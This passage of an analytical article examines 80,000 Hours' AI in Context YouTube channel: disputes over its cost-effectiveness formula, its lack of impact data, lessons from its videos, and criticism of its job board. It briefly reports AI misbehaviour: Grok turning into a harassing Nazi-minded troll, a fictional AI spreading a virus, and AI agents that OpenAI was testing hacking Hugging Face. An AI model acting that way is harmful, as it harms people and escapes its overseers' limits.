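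Trazzi also found that the comparison listed 17 million views for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. That was the total for the institute's whole channel, and the podcast had only about a million. Abramovitch admitted that he had used the whole channel and that the estimate was very uncertain. Where creators had not sent data, he assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video on average, but the average for Trazzi's most viewed podcasts was 12%. Trazzi also complained that some podcasts had bought views through advertising. Abramovitch answered that this did not matter because the advertising was already included in their costs.

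They disagreed most about the weights. The product of the weights was 12 for Miles but only 0.2 for The Inside View, although its second most watched video is an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate for his channel was 2.7. Abramovitch defended Miles's high score by saying he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone had mentioned Miles first. He acknowledged that this sample was biased, because he had found nearly all of them at a venue and a regular social event in San Francisco. He encouraged readers to put their own weights into his spreadsheet.

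That is a reasonable way to use the formula, but the final ranking then mostly reflects one person's tastes. Two well-informed people gave the same channel weights that differed by a factor of more than 13, which is larger than most of the cost differences the exercise was meant to reveal. AI in Context's good result is more reliable than most because the channel also did well on plain views per dollar and Floyd had supplied real viewing data, but it rested on a single successful video. Another commenter pointed out that anyone judging video as a whole must also count the channels that never found an audience.

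Dickens doubted that viewing time was worth measuring this way. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so the formula would overrate long videos. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less.

A few days later, Trazzi published a broader criticism, arguing that evaluators should count actions if the aim is to get people to act. He cited Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video entirely about how to email a political representative about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, worked with the same campaign group as Siliconversations on a video that got 1.4 million views but, as far as he could learn, far fewer emails. He suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether traffic to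 the sites linked under its AI 2027 video had gone up. He acknowledged that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years, which a count of emails would miss.

### Did anyone change their mind or career?

Messinger says the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do. The charity has not published the ages, countries or occupations of the channel's viewers, so outsiders cannot tell how many belong to the young audience it wanted in 2024. In September 2025, Messinger said the team was not yet focusing on the right audience because it first wanted to find out whether it could make good videos.

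In a comment on the retrospective, a reader who works on animal charities asked what the team was evaluating for. She admired the videos but wrote that a large audience "does not equal changing the path we're on", and that the right measures would depend on whether the team wanted awareness, public discussion or political action. Messinger replied that the reader was "basically" right about all of it. The team had no end measure and did not know how much impact it was having. Messinger called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have a clearer answer within three to six months.

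Part of the difficulty is that very rare effects could justify the whole cost. If one view in 10,000 of the AI 2027 video led someone to change their career plans significantly, there would be about 890 such changes, at $180 each. One in a million would mean nine changes, at about $18,000 each. In either case, a survey of 1,000 viewers would probably find none of these people. The charity would do better to ask the people who apply for its advice or use its job board where they first heard of it, and to keep asking for several years.

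Changes of opinion are easier to measure. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about such risks, told Abramovitch and Chen that it surveys people who have seen its media work, including some YouTube videos. In these surveys, an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI threatens humanity's existence and did not change back. A proposal on Manifund would extend the quality-adjusted viewer minute in a similar way, by holding small watch parties in Berkeley and testing how well people understand and reflect on what they watched. These people are unlikely to resemble millions of YouTube viewers, but the tests would still provide more evidence than anyone has published about AI in Context. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public survey of the channel's viewers, no review of its effects and no sign of the measure that Messinger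 hoped to have by the middle of the year.

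## What lessons did 80,000 Hours publish, and what did it change?

The team could not measure its impact, but it could study why people had watched. In her retrospective, Messinger lists her guesses about why the AI 2027 video succeeded. In 2026 the team also published a post about its thumbnails, the small pictures people click to open a video.

### Why the AI 2027 video did well

Messinger puts the choice of topic first in her list of what matters. A BBC film and another YouTuber's video about AI 2027 also did unusually well, so the scenario probably attracted viewers whoever presented it. AI in general was also a popular subject. The forum post *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success* mentions a video by the channel AI Species that reached 8 million views in three weeks, and asks how much of this success came from good presenters and scripts and how much from public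 interest in AI.

Messinger also credits the storytelling, because people want to know how a story ends and can sit back and listen to it. She thinks the video had a strong opening and an emotional ending. Someone who works on another big channel showed the opening to a colleague as an example of genius. One LessWrong reader who already knew the written scenario found Messinger and Floyd's version more moving. Messinger also thinks Floyd is charming and earnest on camera and that his command of the subject comes through.

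The video's cinematic look was partly an accident. The team had meant to make something closer to an explainer from the news site Vox, but Brooks's and Floyd's backgrounds made it more like a film, which stood out on YouTube. Some commenters guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

Finally, the charity announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, other creators recommended it, and the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails, which Messinger calls crucial. The newsletter can explain only the early views, because even if every subscriber had watched once, that would have been less than 6% of the 8.9 million total. Messinger also noticed that the click-through rate, the share of people who click when YouTube shows them the video, rose over time. The strangers YouTube found were therefore keener to watch than the first viewers, many of whom came from the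 newsletter.

She also lists things that she thinks matter less, though she is unsure about them:

- a completely satisfying story arc
- links from other people
- highly produced interviews
- frequent or regular uploads
- watch time and the number of subscribers
- Floyd's face in the thumbnail
- titles that hold something back to make people curious, or that use dramatic words such as "dark reign"

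Hank Green, a well-known science YouTuber, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. He had not recommended another channel that way in a year. Surprisingly, Messinger could find no clear effect on views. She guesses that he brought in subscribers, because many people said they had subscribed on his advice, but she sees no bump in the subscriber graph either. This fits poorly with her view that other creators' recommendations helped the first video.

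### Comparing the two videos

The MechaHitler video reconstructs how Grok went from a fairly neutral commentator to a harassing, Nazi-minded troll, as the team's launch post, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, describes it. By December 2025, it had less than a third as many views as the AI 2027 video. This is partly because it came out later, but even after the MechaHitler video was released, the AI 2027 video got more views on most days.

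By other measures, the second video did better. People were more likely to click on it and watched a larger share of it on average, and likes were about 5.7% of views rather than 4%. Commenters disagreed about whether Floyd had been too generous to Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or too hard on him, but very few people seemed angry. Messinger took the disagreement as a sign that the team had handled a political subject fairly.

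Messinger offered three guesses about why it nevertheless reached fewer people: viewers shared it less, the story trails off in its second half, and a new channel's second video is less exciting than its first. A forum reader suggested that YouTube may also limit the reach of videos that mention violence or sex. Messinger thought the evidence on this was mixed. The video didn't appear on YouTube's "hype" leaderboard despite getting enough votes, but its ratio of comments to views looked normal.

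Sharing directly explains little of the 6.2 million-view gap between the two videos. Traffic from outside YouTube made up 4% of the first video's views (about 356,000) and 1.1% of the second's (about 30,000), a difference that accounts for only about a twentieth of the gap. Sharing could still have mattered if those early visitors prompted YouTube to recommend the video to many more people, but the published figures can't show whether they did.

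The second video's better averages may also result from its smaller audience. When YouTube offers a video to more people, it usually includes some who care less about the subject and stop watching sooner. The averages therefore don't show that the MechaHitler video was better made and drew fewer viewers only through bad luck.

The team's second video also passed a million views, so the first one's success was not a complete fluke. But two videos aren't enough to show what caused it. Both had the same presenter, the same cinematic style and a story, so the team never saw how a video would do without them. The videos also differed in subject, novelty, ending and season, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Messinger's two lists conflict about the ending. She partly blames it for the second video's lower reach, but thinks a satisfying arc matters less. The team would learn more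 from a cheap, plain video on an equally popular subject than from another expensive one.

### Nine to eleven weeks, and mostly writing

The AI 2027 video took about 9 weeks to make and the MechaHitler video about 11. The full cycle, with overlaps, looks like this:

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rest after the previous launch |
| 2–3 | Choosing a topic |
| 4–7 | Writing the script |
| 8 | Two or three days of filming |
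| 9–13 | Interviews, reshoots, editing and launch |

The team keeps a document with dozens of possible topics. It looks for stories it can attach technical points to, and for each of the best ones it drafts titles, openings and arguments for and against. One round of editing can involve more than 200 comments, and the team keeps separate versions for internal feedback, graphics and outside reviewers. It tries to launch on a Wednesday so that it has working days left to change the title and thumbnail.

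Scripts limit how many videos the team can make. A script needs solid research, a strong opening, a storyline and a way to work in the technical parts, and few people can do all of this. The team was still rewriting both scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voice-over. Shorter videos would not help much, Messinger explained in another discussion, because editing time grows with length but the work of finding and shaping a story does not grow in the same way. She also doubted that five-minute videos would do well on YouTube.

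When a forum reader asked whether slow, expensive videos make sense if AGI may come soon, Messinger replied that an average of more than three months per video seemed bad to her. She was unsure whether the team should aim for about one a week.

### Testing thumbnails

The team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* (2026). It starts with a few favourites, and YouTube shows different ones to different viewers and compares the results. If a thumbnail or the video is doing well, the team makes similar thumbnails. If nothing stands out, it tries something very different. It usually changes the title at a different time so it can tell which change made the difference.

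A thumbnail test runs for about six hours. Results often shift noticeably between the third hour and the sixth, then settle, though this depends on how many views the channel gets. Someone watches the results almost continuously for the first few days and stops showing any thumbnail that is clearly failing. When views are low, the team sometimes stops testing and leaves the best thumbnail up while YouTube looks for the right audience. The team once tried to pick winners before launch with paid advertising, but the ad results did not match those after launch well.

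At least two of the three winning thumbnails were made after launch, which the team takes as a sign that winners are hard to predict. But if most of the thumbnails were made after launch, most winners would be too, even if the team learned nothing from the early results. With dozens of candidates and short tests, some will also win by luck.

The team found that large text works well in thumbnails and that graphs are "surprisingly strong". Floyd's face helps, but not always. This partly revises the retrospective, in which Messinger listed it among the things that matter less. Quoting an enthusiastic comment sometimes works, and the team suspects the comment has to be very specific. These are useful hints for other channels, but they come from three videos with the same host.

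### What should viewers do next?

Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but was not sure what. Readers had raised this problem since the first week. The forum reader who felt dread after the AI 2027 video compared it to climate campaigns that announce the end of the world and tell people to protest. This reader pointed out that many young viewers would not even finish college before 2027, and said future videos should give them practical steps. A reader from an animal charity suggested choosing the request to fit the goal. The team could ask viewers to post their worries and questions if it wanted public discussion, but if it wanted them to contact politicians, it should prepare them for that during the video.

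The links under the AI 2027 video gave viewers a list of options, which is weaker than one clear request, and there is little sign that the links brought many people to the charity. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reported that website visits fell that year, mainly because the charity had cut back on marketing. Traffic from the videos did not make up for the drop. The job board also missed its target for clicks in the last quarter, when its staff were concentrating on another product.

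The most serious objection was that the video's links led viewers to jobs at companies trying to build the technology it warns about. An academic who works on AI safety clicked through from the video in its first week and found a prominent link to careers and then to jobs, where three of the top five were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The academic wrote under Messinger and Floyd's launch post that if 1% of viewers considered a change of career, tens of thousands of people would follow this path.

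The academic gave several reasons to worry. Some safety work at AI companies had helped them sell products and make their models more capable, including training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop. Policy staff had made the companies look more trustworthy than they were. The academic had written a report on trustworthy AI with OpenAI researchers, which led the academic to trust the company more, but its leaders were then drawing up the kind of exit terms that Kokotajlo refused to accept. Everyone from OpenAI who worked on that report had since left. The flow of idealistic people into companies had also weakened university research, which could have provided independent criticism and advice to governments.

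The academic thought it was possible to do good inside an AI company, but that it takes skill and experience, which many young viewers lack. The proposed remedies were modest. 80,000 Hours could keep these jobs off the top of the list in the week of a launch, mark them as high-risk, or direct people to the article first. It could even require people to answer a short questionnaire, as brokers do for risky investments.

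Geoffrey Miller, who had also criticised the March strategy, wanted the charity to remove the companies' jobs altogether, and said that some of them involved lobbying, propaganda or making AI more capable. Conor, who answered for the job board, replied that its policy was to exclude jobs at the leading companies if they involved making AI more capable, and asked which ones Miller meant. He said the board tried to include only jobs that could really contribute to safety, and he wanted readers to report any that were "safety in name only".

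Another reader, Jason, objected that the board describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, so applicants will assume that the work itself is good. He said that if the charity listed a job because a careful person would do less harm in it than someone else, it should say so. Conor replied that the board would never list a job for that reason, or one that people would have to do badly to do good. He said it might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but one of the board's users would make it better, though he could not think of an example.

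Conor answers Jason well but Miller only in part, because Miller also believes that nobody can keep a superintelligence aligned and that safety work at these companies therefore only gives false comfort. Conor does not address the academic's main point, that a job can be worth listing for an experienced applicant and still be a bad first suggestion for someone who has just watched half an hour of video. Marking such jobs more clearly would take the charity very little effort.

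The number of viewers this affected is unknown. The charity surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements made through its job board, but these include people who came from any source, not only video. The organisations also got more weak applicants from the board than in 2024, but 80,000 Hours does not say whether video viewers were among them.

The charity's message to people at AI companies has since become more critical. Its posts from autumn 2026, the latest of which is *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), include two on this subject by Rob Wiblin, a podcast host. He asks staff to reconsider whether their job is their best way to help, and to move if it isn't. He thinks making AI more capable looks worse than it used to, and there is less and less need to help with purely commercial work. But he also wants more staff to speak up inside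 the companies, so he has not adopted Miller's view. As his reason, he cites the prospect that the companies may soon be able to hand AI research over to AI, not the argument about the job board.

### The third video

AI in Context released its third long video on 10 March 2026. It is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, longtime AI risk researchers who gave up on solving the problem in time and turned to warning the public. Messinger and Floyd said their first two videos had been "circling around" their central message. They wanted to present, at least once, a complete argument for why people might lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. The video also addresses Matt Reardon's complaint that the first one made no argument.

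The team kept the story format by adapting the book's fictional scenario, in which an AI called Sable spreads a virus. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours to understand his worldview. He also spoke to Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress; Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They have a range of views on the book, and the team explains where it agrees and disagrees with the book. This is a clear improvement on the AI 2027 video, in which Floyd presented his experts as disagreeing only about timing.

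Messinger and Floyd admitted that they could have done better on next steps for viewers. They built a new landing page that sorts visitors by whether they need more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. Before the book came out, Messinger had suggested that other organisations make a similar page for people who had just read it. The new page gives viewers a clearer path into the field, but most of them will never change careers. Daniel Friedrich, a forum reader, noticed that it had little for people who don't want to work in AI safety, such as places to donate or ways to meet others.

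Other forum readers liked the production and the story. Jacob Peacock, who has researched documentaries about factory farming, thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. Simon Newstead did not understand why Sable's virus stopped at 10%, or why the AI acted as it did when humanity died out. These are two people's reactions, but they suggest that when a video combines a full argument with a thriller, viewers who can't follow the plot may miss the argument too.

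By May 2026, the channel's third video had passed a million views. 80,000 Hours gave no more precise figure for it, but gave separate counts for the first two videos, including over 3 million for the MechaHitler video. The third was probably well behind both. The channel had also won a Webby, an internet award, for best documentary storytelling by public vote, though 80,000 Hours did not say for which video.

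### More staff, but not more videos

The third video came out more than five months after the second, longer than the three months Messinger had considered acceptable. She and Floyd blamed the holidays and the project's ambition, and the team had also experimented with a much longer writing period. During the wait, the team grew from two to four full-time people, as Brooks joined permanently and Sage Bergerson came in to run operations. The team planned to have Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer work on three scripts in parallel.

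In spring 2026, 80,000 Hours still called scripts the team's "main bottleneck" and advertised for someone to work beside Floyd in Berkeley as a writing partner, project manager and assistant. The new hire would read drafts for places where viewers might get confused or click away, rewrite passages when Floyd was stuck, and ask him whether he was avoiding any part of the writing. The job could also include viewer research and translations. Forum readers had suggested other languages in the first week, when a Berlin AI safety group offered to help with German.

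In May, 80,000 Hours published a second advertisement, for a senior operations manager who would develop a second channel, start an online community for viewers and bring the videos to Chinese platforms such as Bilibili and WeChat. A fourth video was in production with Brooks as its creative lead. But in September, six months after the last release, the charity's video page still listed only three long videos, and there is no sign that a fourth had been released by early December.

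Outside AI in Context, 80,000 Hours began making videos faster. About 20 people joined the charity in the first half of 2026, and it planned to release much more content and finish it faster. By August, 80,000 Hours (2026) had renamed its podcast team the "studio team". Its hosts now talk straight to the camera about current events, a much simpler format than Floyd's films. They made many such videos after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one became the charity's most popular monologue so far. 80,000 Hours has not published costs or watch hours for these videos, so outsiders can't tell whether they are better value than the films. They show that the charity can respond to news within days or weeks, which AI in Context has never managed. Some also address the old complaint about next steps. Alongside a video on how AI cyberattacks could lead to human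 extinction, the charity gives worried viewers two things to do right away.
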